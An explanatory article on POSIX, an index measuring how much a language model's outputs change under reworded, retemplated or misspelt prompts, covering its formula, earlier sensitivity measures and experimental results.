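# POSIX, an index of how much a language model's responses depend on prompt wording

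## What prompt sensitivity is and how it was measured before POSIX

POSIX (PrOmpt Sensitivity IndeX) measures a large language model's prompt sensitivity, which is how much its output changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its intent. A score of 0 means no measured sensitivity, and the scale has no upper limit. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues introduced the index in *POSIX* (2024). The index is unrelated to the operating-system standard of the same name.

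A poster by Chatterjee and colleagues gives an example with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. When asked "Are you familiar with the principles of Buddhism?", the model replied that it was and described Buddhism as a philosophy and spiritual practice from ancient India. When asked "How much do you understand Buddhism?", it replied "0.000001% (just kidding, but I'm not a Buddhist scholar either!)". Only the first question got a useful answer, though a person who wants to learn about Buddhism might type either. The two questions do differ a little, since the first calls for a yes or no and the second for an amount.

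Anwoy Chatterjee and Tanmoy Chakraborty of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi developed the index with H S V N S Kowndinya Renduchintala and Sumit Bhatia of Adobe's research lab in India. *POSIX* went online on 3 October 2024 and appeared that November in Findings of EMNLP 2024, a companion volume to a large conference on natural language processing.

Chatterjee and colleagues point out that most benchmarks measure a model's performance with a single prompt template, and that the model cards developers publish with new models often contain no analysis of prompt sensitivity. They argue that users will generally prefer the less sensitive of two models with similar benchmark scores, because users cannot find the best wording every time and a wording that works best for every model may not exist.

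Later work supports this concern. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) made minimal changes to prompts from earlier studies of gender bias in language models, and the measured bias often shifted or reversed direction. Larger and newer models are also sensitive to small prompt changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or stray spaces, lowered accuracy across six multiple-choice benchmarks by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5.

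### Terms and datasets

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. For long responses this product is tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which equals the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-likelihood is about −1.02 (using the natural logarithm).

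This probability depends on both the response and the prompt. POSIX takes a response that a model wrote after one prompt and calculates how probable the same words would have been after another prompt. This calculation doesn't require generating any new text.

Developers train a base model only to predict the next token of text. They turn it into an instruct model, which some call a chat model, by training it further to follow instructions, and often also on human preferences. One might expect this further training to make the model's responses depend less on how instructions are worded.

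The prompt template is the fixed text and punctuation around a question. For multiple-choice questions, the default template in the POSIX experiments has "Q:" before the question, the options marked (A) to (D) on the next line, and "A:" at the end. Some alternatives use "QUESTION:" or "question::" in place of "Q:", and another uses a hyphen instead of the colon. These changes don't affect the meaning of the question. A prompt can also contain few-shot examples, which are solved examples placed before the question; a zero-shot prompt has none. The examples normally follow the same template as the question, so changing the template of a few-shot prompt changes the examples too.

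Chatterjee and colleagues used three datasets. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 domains. They left out some of its questions, mostly from a part on moral scenarios, because these were flagged for violence or bias when they tried to paraphrase them with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They also sampled 5,000 open-ended questions and requests from Alpaca, such as how best to store fresh berries, and 2,700 examples across 23 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). They varied only the template on BBH because many of its tasks consist of logical or numerical expressions, where a single misspelt character can change the question's meaning and a paraphrase is often impossible.

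### Earlier measures

The most obvious way to measure sensitivity is to change the prompt and see how accuracy changes. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, did this on a large scale in HELM, a benchmark that compared 30 models. They altered the test questions in mild, natural ways, such as changing the capitalisation or adding common misspellings, and took the model's worst result across the versions of each question, so in effect a model got credit only if it answered every version correctly. Scores could drop steeply. TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on NarrativeQA, a question-answering test. Liang and colleagues did not apply the method to long-form generation, where it is hard to define uniformly what the correct output should be after the prompt is changed.

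A year later, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of the template alone in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar of plausible templates that differ in capitalization, separators, spacing and the numbering of options, and measured a model's accuracy on a dataset with each template. The performance spread is the highest of these accuracies minus the lowest. Over 53 tasks, with ten randomly chosen templates for each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the difference between two templates reached 76 points. Because only ten templates were sampled per task, the spread across all the templates in the grammar is at least as large.

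Calculating the spread requires only a model's answers, so Sclar and colleagues could apply it to GPT-3.5, whose weights are not public. To save on queries, they used earlier results to choose which format to test next. They used half of a fixed budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. With 320 formats per task, the median spread was 6.4 points, and the average cost was under ten dollars a task.

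The spread misses any change that cancels out in the average. Suppose a test has ten questions, and a model answers numbers 1 to 7 correctly with one template and numbers 4 to 10 with another. It scores 70% both times and its spread is zero, although six of the ten answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. HELM's worst-case accuracy would catch this, since the model answers only four questions correctly with both templates. Such cancellation is plausible, since *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that tested four models, found that a single template is rarely the best or the worst for all examples. On average, 54% of the variability at the level of single examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example.

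In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used attack algorithms to find typos, synonyms and irrelevant extra sentences that lower a model's performance, producing 4,788 adversarial prompts. Their benchmark is better known as PromptBench, the name under which the paper first appeared. Its measure, the performance drop rate, is 1 minus the ratio of performance with the altered prompt to performance with the original. A 20-point fall gives a rate of 0.25 if performance starts at 80%, and 0.5 if it starts at 40%. The two methods that replaced words had average drop rates of 0.31 and 0.33, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 for the two that added sentences.

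These rates probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, because an algorithm that searches for harmful wordings will find worse ones than a typical user would happen to write. The altered prompts do make sense, though, since at least 85% of the people Zhu and colleagues asked found them acceptable.

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, measured how often a model's answer changes, regardless of accuracy. They held the prompt fixed, generated n altered versions of a sentence the model had to classify, and collected its n + 1 predictions for the original and altered sentences. Their variation ratio is s = 1 − f/(n + 1), where f is the number of times the most common prediction occurs. If all predictions agree, s is 0. The same formula works for rewordings of the prompt.

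The effect of the choice of measure is easiest to see in models that are always wrong. Imagine a test on which the correct answer is always "A" and each question is worded six ways. One model answers "B" every time. Another cycles through "B", "C" and "D", giving each answer twice per question.

| Measure | Model that always answers "B" | Model that answers "B", "C", "D" in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy (HELM) | 0 | 0 |
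| Performance spread | 0 | 0 |
| Performance drop rate | undefined (0 divided by 0) | undefined (0 divided by 0) |
| Variation ratio | 0 | 0.67 |

The second model is more sensitive in the ordinary sense of the word, because its answer depends on the wording and the first model's does not. The three measures based on accuracy give both models the same result, because they treat all wrong answers alike. This is Chatterjee and colleagues' main objection to using accuracy as a stand-in for sensitivity. The objection does not apply to the variation ratio, but it is fair and still relevant, since Romanou and colleagues also report the drop in accuracy and the range between best and worst.

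The variation ratio is based on counting matching answers, so it would treat each rewording of the same answer as a new response. Lu and colleagues point out that two texts can mean the same thing yet differ greatly in words and length. They avoided this problem by using GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems with numerical answers, but that leaves most open-ended writing unmeasured. The ratio also depends on how the model picks its tokens. It was higher when they drew each token at random from the most probable candidates than when they always took the most probable one.

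Lu and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation (−0.88) between sensitivity and accuracy across their models and prompts. A separate index of sensitivity is still useful because a correlation of averages leaves room for exceptions. An extreme example is a model that always answers "B", which is neither sensitive nor accurate.

### Four properties of a better index

Chatterjee and colleagues wanted one number that would work for both multiple-choice answers and free text and reflect four properties of a model's responses to a set of prompts with the same intent. They call these properties response diversity, response distribution entropy, semantic coherence and variance in confidence.

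Response diversity is the number of different responses. The poster by Chatterjee and colleagues compares the answers A, B, C, A, A, D with the answers A, B, B, A, B, A. The first sequence has four distinct answers and the second has two, so the first should count as more sensitive. But the variation ratio is 0.5 for both, because it depends only on the share of the most common answer, which is three out of six in each.

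Entropy describes how evenly the responses are spread. It is zero when all responses are the same and grows as they divide more evenly over more alternatives. The poster compares the sequences A, A, A, A, A, B and A, B, A, B, A, B. Both contain two distinct answers, but in the first only one of six wordings changed the answer, while in the second the answers are split evenly. The first has an entropy of 0.65 bits and the second 1 bit. Entropy overlaps a good deal with diversity, the number of distinct answers. The two sequences that illustrate diversity also differ in entropy, at 1.79 bits against 1, so counting the distinct answers may add little once their frequencies are known.

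For free text, sensitivity also depends on semantic coherence, and should be higher when the responses are less similar in meaning. Two differently worded replies that both recommend keeping berries dry and cold should indicate less sensitivity than a reply about ancient India and a joke. Similarity of meaning would not be enough alone, because a model can give the same response to two prompts but assign it quite different probabilities.

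Variance in confidence covers that possibility. Suppose a model answers "B" to two wordings of a question, giving it a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.4 under the second, where the three other options get 0.2 each. The answers are identical, but the log-likelihood of "B" has fallen from about −0.11 to −0.92, and a slightly different third wording might change the answer. Whether this counts as sensitivity is a matter of definition, since a user who reads the two replies would notice no difference. Chatterjee and colleagues hold that it does, and more recent work gives some support for looking beyond the output. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to a prompt can severely disturb how a model combines the parts of its input even when the output stays the same.

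None of the four properties depends on whether a response is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence under every wording should count as perfectly insensitive. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore began with a condition on probabilities alone. If two prompts have the same intent, a response to one should be about as probable after the other.

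## How POSIX is computed

POSIX measures how much a model's responses depend on prompt wording. The calculation starts from an intent-aligned prompt set, a group of prompts that differ in wording, template or spelling but ask for the same thing. In most experiments, Chatterjee and colleagues used sets of 21 prompts, each made up of an original and 20 variants of one kind. They made three kinds of variants, so each original prompt had 60 variants in all.

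### The prompt variants

Each spelling variant has errors in one, two, four or eight randomly chosen tokens of the question. An error adds a letter, leaves one out, swaps two neighbouring letters, or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. These types of error come from a 1993 study by Brooks, Gorman and Kendall of spelling among 11- and 15-year-olds. Using five random seeds (numbers that fix the outcome of random choices) for each of the four error counts gave 20 variants. Eight errors do little to a long exam question, but they would leave hardly any words intact in a seven-word question such as "How much do you know about Buddhism?"

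The 20 templates are based on the grammar of Sclar and colleagues. Some differ from the default only by a space after the colon or by lower-case letters. Others use commas or double vertical bars instead of line breaks, or put a tab between "QUESTION" and the question. Sclar and colleagues changed only the capitalisation of labels like this, to preserve the meaning, but the POSIX templates also swap "Q" for "Question" and "A" for "Answer". The POSIX templates vary less in how they mark the options of an MMLU question. They all use (A) to (D), while the grammar also allows Roman numerals and square brackets.

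GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 20 paraphrases of each original prompt. For "Explain the concept of cognitive biases", these included "Expound on the concept of cognitive biases" and "Interpret the idea of cognitive biases", the second of which is not quite the same request. The formula for POSIX has no term for how well the prompts match in intent, so a paraphrase that changes the meaning can raise the score even if the model responds sensibly to both versions.

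For the fourth condition, the Mixture, Chatterjee and colleagues drew 21 variants evenly from the three kinds.

### From responses to a score

The model first writes a response to each prompt in the set. Chatterjee and colleagues had it write five tokens on MMLU, which is enough for an answer letter, and 30 on Alpaca, which is a sentence or two. Differences that would have appeared later in a longer response don't affect the score.

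They then calculated how probable each response would have been after each of the other prompts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes how to do this in a single pass. The model processes the prompt and the response together, and one adds up the log-probabilities it assigns to the response's tokens. By contrast, generating a response takes a separate step for every token.

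For a set of N prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, with responses y₁, y₂ and so on, the sensitivity ψ (psi) is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · | log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ) |

Both sums run from 1 to N. P(yⱼ | xⱼ) is the probability of response yⱼ given xⱼ, the prompt that produced it. P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability of the same response given another prompt, xᵢ. Lⱼ is the number of tokens in yⱼ.

If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Because POSIX uses a ratio, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 counts exactly as much as a fall from 0.3 to 0.2. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes POSIX as averaging the difference between the probabilities, but that would count the first fall three times as much as the second. A doubling and a halving have logarithms of the same size with opposite signs, and the absolute value removes the sign so that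 they don't cancel out. Dividing by Lⱼ gives an average per token. Otherwise, long responses would tend to get higher scores because differences can add up over more tokens. Terms with i = j are always zero, so the formula divides by N(N − 1) and not by N².

POSIX is the average of ψ over the M prompt sets of a dataset:

POSIX = (1/M) · Σₖ ψₖ

For example, a model given two wordings of a multiple-choice question might respond with one token each time, "B" after prompt 1 and "C" after prompt 2.

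| | Response "B" | Response "C" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after prompt 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability after prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Absolute log ratio | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 |

The two log ratios add up to 2.30, and dividing by N(N − 1) = 2 gives ψ ≈ 1.15.

Now suppose the model answers "B" both times, with a probability of 0.9 after prompt 1 and 0.6 after prompt 2. Its accuracy is the same for both wordings and its variation ratio is zero, but both terms of the sum are ln 1.5, so ψ ≈ 0.41.

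Scores are easier to interpret after undoing the logarithm. Llama 2 7B scored 1.12 on MMLU when the template varied. Since e^1.12 is about 3.1, switching templates typically changed the probability of a response by a factor of about 3 per token, or about 270 over a five-token response. This assumes the logarithms are natural. Chatterjee and colleagues don't state the base, but they used the software library PyTorch, which works with natural logarithms.

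Dividing by length dilutes changes that are concentrated in a few tokens, though Chatterjee and colleagues hold that it makes POSIX comparable for responses of any length. If a rewording makes the answer letter ten times less probable and doesn't change the probabilities of the other tokens, a five-token response contributes 0.46 and a 30-token response only 0.08. Changes can also cancel within a response, because the absolute value applies to the whole response rather than to each token. If one token becomes twice as probable and the next half as probable, the term is zero.

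### Relation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities that it gives to all possible responses. POSIX samples these distributions only at the responses that the model generated, so Gao and Kreiss describe it a little too broadly when they say that it quantifies how "output distributions change". Suppose a model answers "B" after two prompts with a probability of 0.6 each time, but gives the other 0.4 to "C" after the first prompt and to "D" after the second. Then ψ is zero, although the distributions differ a good deal.

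A standard measure of the difference between two whole distributions, p and q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define it as

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible text y. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is also the average log ratio that one would get by drawing a very large number of texts from p. Because there are infinitely many possible texts, researchers usually estimate the divergence by drawing a limited number and averaging their log ratios.

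POSIX resembles an estimate of the KL divergence between a model's response distributions after two prompts. If the model samples its response yⱼ to prompt xⱼ from its own probabilities, the log of P(yⱼ | xⱼ)/P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is a single-sample estimate of that divergence. POSIX takes the absolute value of this log ratio and divides it by the length of the response, so its average is no longer the KL divergence.

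The absolute value makes a large difference when the distributions are similar. Amini and colleagues note that the log ratio of a single text can be negative, even though the KL divergence can't. These negative values offset some of the positive ones in the KL divergence, but they add to the total in POSIX. Suppose "B" and "C" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after one prompt and 0.4 and 0.6 after the other. The KL divergence is 0.08, but the average absolute log ratio is 0.41, about five times as large.

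The comparison with the KL divergence holds only for responses sampled at random. Chatterjee and colleagues don't say whether they sampled tokens this way or always took the most probable one. If they always took the most probable token, ψ depends only on the probabilities of the model's most likely responses.

For multiple-choice questions, scoring every option easily gives the whole distribution. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares distributions using the KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and also reports how often the answer changes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and always lies between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.69. It is 0.28 in the example where "B" stays at 0.6 and the rest moves from "C" to "D". *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence because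 the KL divergence can become arbitrarily large when a word is likely after one prompt and almost impossible after another.

POSIX has no upper limit either, so a single bad wording can dominate ψ. In a set of 21 prompts, for example, 20 might lead to one answer and the last to another. Suppose each answer has a probability of 0.9 after the prompts that produce it and 0.0001 after the others. Only 40 of the 420 ordered pairs contribute to ψ, but each contributes 9.1, so ψ is 0.87. It would also be 0.87 if the probabilities differed by a factor of 2.4 in every pair. A user could fix the problem in the first case by avoiding one wording, but that wouldn't work in the second.

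*Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of how language models handle physics problems, instead scores a fixed response, measuring how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops between versions of a problem. It uses the share of changed answers only as a secondary check, partly because that share misses shifts in confidence that leave the answer the same. Chatterjee and colleagues also count such shifts. But the study's method needs a known correct answer, which most Alpaca requests don't have.

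### The effect of confidence on the score

Chatterjee and colleagues wanted scores they could compare across models, and they argue that probability ratios allow this because ratios are "immune to scale". A ratio does cancel any factor common to both probabilities. But a confident model's probabilities can't all differ from a less confident model's by the same factor, because each model's probabilities have to add up to 1.

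A constructed example, not taken from Chatterjee and colleagues, shows how confidence affects ψ. Two models both answer one wording of a question with "large" and another wording with "big". The confident model gives its answer to each wording a probability of 0.9 and the synonym 0.05, so its ψ is ln 18 ≈ 2.89. The hesitant model gives them 0.3 and 0.2, so its ψ is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. A user would get the same replies from both models, but the confident one scores as about seven times more sensitive.

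ψ ranks the two models correctly as a measure of how strongly the wording controls the output. The hesitant model could easily have written either word after either prompt, so its choice was largely chance, while the confident model's choice depended almost entirely on the wording. But ψ ranks them incorrectly as a measure of how much the wording matters to a reader.

The second example changes a single model's confidence without changing its preferred answers. Suppose "B" and "C" are the only possible answers, and "B" has a probability of 0.6 after one prompt and 0.4 after the other. If the model gives the more probable answer each time, ψ is 0.41. Halving the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The probabilities of "B" become 0.69 and 0.31. The preferred answers are still "B" and "C", but ψ doubles to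 0.81. When the preferred answers agree, halving the temperature can lower ψ instead. If "B" starts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, ψ falls from 0.41 to 0.36.

The extra training that instruct models receive tends to make them more confident, which complicates comparisons with base models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Alignment tuning, such as training on human preferences, typically cut it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall and by as much as 10 at the start of a response. The effect on POSIX may be especially strong because Chatterjee and colleagues scored only the first 5 or 30 tokens.

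*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers language models choose, found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the answers in every pair of models it measured. The drop was present in the models' own probabilities, so the decoding settings did not cause it. If an instruct model has a higher POSIX score than its base model, some of the gap may therefore reflect greater confidence, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

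### The test of the four properties

Chatterjee and colleagues checked whether ψ follows the four properties they wanted it to reflect, because the formula doesn't count distinct answers or compare their meanings directly. They plotted ψ against each property, pooling the results for all eight models in their main comparison and every kind of prompt variant. For variance in confidence, they used only sets in which all the responses were identical.

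To measure similarity of meaning, they used GTE-large, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity. For every property except the number of distinct responses, they divided the range of values into bins and plotted the average ψ in each bin.

On MMLU, average ψ changed as intended, rising with the number of distinct responses, with entropy and with variance in confidence, and falling as the responses became more similar. Chatterjee and colleagues present similar plots for Alpaca as further support.

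These four results are not independent, since diversity overlaps with entropy and a set with many distinct responses will usually have low similarity too. The result for variance follows almost directly from the formula, because when all responses are identical, ψ is the average gap between the log-likelihoods of that response after different prompts, divided by its length. Averaging within bins hides how far individual prompt sets are from the trend, and pooling all models in the plots hides whether the trend holds for each one.

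POSIX is least reliable as a measure of differences in meaning. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that when two responses express the same meaning in very different words, their probabilities may change a lot from prompt to prompt. Even "B" and "(B)" count as different responses in the formula.

A correlation with properties that the designers chose also doesn't show that the index predicts harm to users. Testing that would require comparing ψ with something outside the model's probabilities, such as people's ratings of how much the replies vary in usefulness.

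### Computing cost

Chatterjee and colleagues name the amount of computation POSIX requires as one of its main limitations. The number of cross-scorings is O(MN²), so it grows in proportion to the number of prompt sets and to the square of the number of prompts in each. A set of 21 prompts requires 21 responses and 21 × 20 = 420 cross-scorings. The roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU would therefore require almost six million cross-scorings for one model and one kind of variant. Measuring accuracy with the same prompts would take about 294,000 responses and no cross-scoring.

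Chatterjee and colleagues ran their experiments on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Because ψ is an average over pairs of prompts, a random sample of the pairs could give a useful estimate with less computation. The researchers have released their code and the generated paraphrases, and their *POSIX* poster advertises a Python package, prompt-sensitivity-index, for calculating the index on other models.

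## What changes a model's POSIX score

In Chatterjee and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the type of rewording and the presence of a solved example had fairly consistent effects on a model's POSIX score, but instruction tuning and model size did not. The experiments tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and OLMo models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

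The table shows the zero-shot scores that *POSIX* reports for the eight models in the main comparison.

| Model | MMLU, spelling | MMLU, templates | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, spelling | Alpaca, templates | Alpaca, paraphrases | BBH, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 1.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
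| Llama 3 8B | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.09 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.07 | 1.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.11 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.53 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 1.30 |

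### Type of variation

Template changes had the largest effect on MMLU for all eight models. Llama 2 7B scored 1.12 with varied templates, 0.16 with paraphrases and 0.08 with spelling errors. On Alpaca, paraphrases had the largest effect for every model except the two OLMo models. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore advise people who write multiple-choice prompts to work on the template, and people who ask open-ended questions to work on the phrasing.

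Part of the template effect on MMLU may have little to do with the answers. A five-token response is longer than an answer letter, so after answering "B", a base model may start writing another question, probably copying the label from its prompt. "QUESTION:" is a much more likely continuation if the prompt contains "QUESTION:" than if it contains "Q:", so the score would rise even if the answer stayed the same.

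*POSIX* also concludes that multiple-choice questions are more sensitive overall, because the Mixture score is higher on MMLU than on Alpaca for seven of the eight models (0.82 against 0.27 for Llama 2 7B). But this conclusion depends on dividing by response length. If responses used their full 5 tokens on MMLU and 30 on Alpaca, the log-likelihood of a whole Llama 2 7B response changed by about 4.1 on MMLU and 8.1 on Alpaca. Under the same assumption, the order also reverses for the other six models. The eighth model, Llama 2 7B Chat, already has the higher score on Alpaca (0.50 against 0.44).

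Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside the models. They treat the log-probability of the next token as a function of the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes at each layer from the text so far. If two prompts lead to hidden states h₀ and h₁ that are close together, then approximately

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

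where y is a possible next token and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The gradient g describes how steeply the log-probability of y changes as the hidden state moves away from h₀. For a response of one token, the left side is the quantity that POSIX averages. It has to be small if either the gradient or the distance is small enough.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between versions of the same question grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. In an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison, images of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers.

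A high bound allows a large difference in log-probability but doesn't cause one, so they also intervened directly by copying the hidden state from one prompt into the model's processing of another. In Qwen1.5 4B, a model from Alibaba, copying it three quarters of the way through the layers reduced the average difference in the log-probability of the correct answer from 2.49 to 0.73. Some reduction was almost certain, since the copying removes part of what differs between the two prompts.

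Liu and Chu also found that templates matter a great deal. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and calculated how much of the variation in the models' logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) came from the template and how much from the question. The template explained more than the question in nine of their 11 models. This fits the MMLU results, but it is weaker support than it seems. Some of the templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a letter is less likely to come next. Logits can also all rise or fall by the same amount without changing any probability.

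Liu and Chu's results on typos seem to conflict with those in *POSIX*, perhaps because the two studies used different kinds of paraphrase. In most of Liu and Chu's tests, typos moved the hidden state further than paraphrases did, even on Alpaca, where paraphrases usually have the higher POSIX score. Their paraphrases, written by GPT-5.4, replaced exactly one, two or three words, so most tokens stayed the same. In the 2024 *POSIX* experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo could rewrite the whole request. For example, "Describe the best way to store fresh berries" became "Provide instructions on how to store fresh berries for maximum freshness". A typo plausibly disturbs a model more than swapping in a synonym does, but less than rewriting the whole sentence.

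### Few-shot examples

Chatterjee and colleagues tested few-shot prompts on MMLU with four models and three types of variation. One solved example lowered the score in all 12 combinations. The scores for template changes were:

| Model | No example | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
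| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.46 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

For Mistral 7B, changing the template typically changed the probability of a response by a factor of 3.4 per token when the prompt contained no example, and by a factor of 1.2 when it contained one. A likely reason is that the example shows what should follow "A:", which a base model must otherwise infer from the punctuation. Adding more examples usually made little further difference. With paraphrases, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 0.16 to 0.04 with one example and stayed there with more.

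Mistral 7B Instruct is the exception. Its template score hardly changed with one example and fell more with the second, but with three it was still almost five times Mistral 7B's. *POSIX* does not explain why. Developers usually train instruct models with special markers around the user's message, and the templates listed in the paper contain none. If the experiments left the markers out, the prompts were in a format unfamiliar to the instruct models, which may explain the result.

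Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, also found the steepest drop between zero examples and one. They used a different measure, PromptSensiScore. For each question, it is the average difference in the model's results over all pairs of prompts:

S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / (number of pairs)

The sum runs over all pairs of prompts, and Y(p) is 1 if the answer to prompt p is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For open-ended requests, Y is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a judge model. PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all questions. Twelve prompts make 66 pairs. If a model answers correctly with nine of the prompts and wrongly with the other three, 9 × 3 = 27 pairs differ, so S is 27/66, or about 0.41. Zhuo and colleagues consider an average below 0.1 to be high robustness.

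Another study tested four Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 110 billion parameters with up to seven examples in the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, adding examples noticeably reduced sensitivity but hardly improved accuracy, so the examples did more than help the models find the right answers. The larger models kept becoming less sensitive as the number of examples grew. In the 2024 POSIX experiments, the second and third examples had little effect, perhaps partly because those experiments used 7B models.

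### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. With template changes on MMLU, the instruct model scored lower than its base model in every family except Mistral. On BBH, also with template changes, the direction reversed in all four families. Mistral's instruct model scored 0.54, down from 0.97 for its base model, while the other three instruct models scored higher than their base models. Both datasets mostly call for short answers, so it is hard to see a general rule that predicts the reversal.

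On Alpaca, instruct models in all four families scored higher than their base models with paraphrases and with spelling errors. The largest increase with paraphrases was in Llama 2 7B, from 0.25 for the base model to 0.66 for the instruct model. With template changes, instruct models scored lower than their base models in three families and level with them in Llama 3.

Greater confidence could explain both parts of this pattern, because it raises ψ when two prompts lead to different responses and can lower it when they lead to the same one. A new template doesn't change the request, so the response may well stay the same. A paraphrase is more likely to change the first words of the response, and a confident model gives a very low probability to the opening it produced for the other wording.

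To separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of training on human preferences, Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B only on FLAN, a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. On MMLU templates, the FLAN version of Llama 2 scored 0.23, compared with 1.12 for the base model and 0.81 for the chat model. The FLAN version of Mistral scored 0.67, compared with 1.22 for the base model and 1.46 for the instruct model. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because FLAN contains many multiple-choice questions in a variety of templates. If so, the models improved through practice with varied templates, and the improvement probably would not carry over to other kinds of variation. Indeed, when the MMLU prompts varied in spelling errors, the FLAN versions scored slightly higher than the base models.

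On paraphrased Alpaca prompts, the FLAN version of Llama 2 scored 0.27, about the same as the base model, while the chat model scored 0.66. Instruction tuning alone doesn't seem to raise the score. Preference training may explain the chat model's higher score, but that model's training data also differed from FLAN, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

A year later, the same four researchers used POSIX to compare ways of training in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025). Instruction tuning adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that is higher when the model assigns the training text a lower probability. The conventional loss counts only the response tokens. The researchers gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Excluding the case where both weights are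 zero, there are 35 combinations. They trained five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets with each combination, for a total of 525 models, and measured the models' sensitivity on variants of 5,000 Alpaca prompts.

The conventional loss gave the lowest POSIX score in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. This is weak evidence against it, because with 35 combinations to choose from, any one of them would give the lowest score in about 0.4 of the 15 pairings by chance. There is stronger evidence in two other results. The conventional loss often produced a model more sensitive to prompt wording than the base model, as it did for Llama 3 8B on all three datasets, and lower weights on the response consistently reduced sensitivity.

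A model trained with a low weight on the response also learns less about how to respond. If this leaves it less confident, its POSIX score may fall without any benefit to users. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a moderate weight, because the models also have to perform well on benchmarks. One of the three training datasets was a cleaned version of Alpaca, so some of the models had probably seen the original prompts in training, but not the variants.

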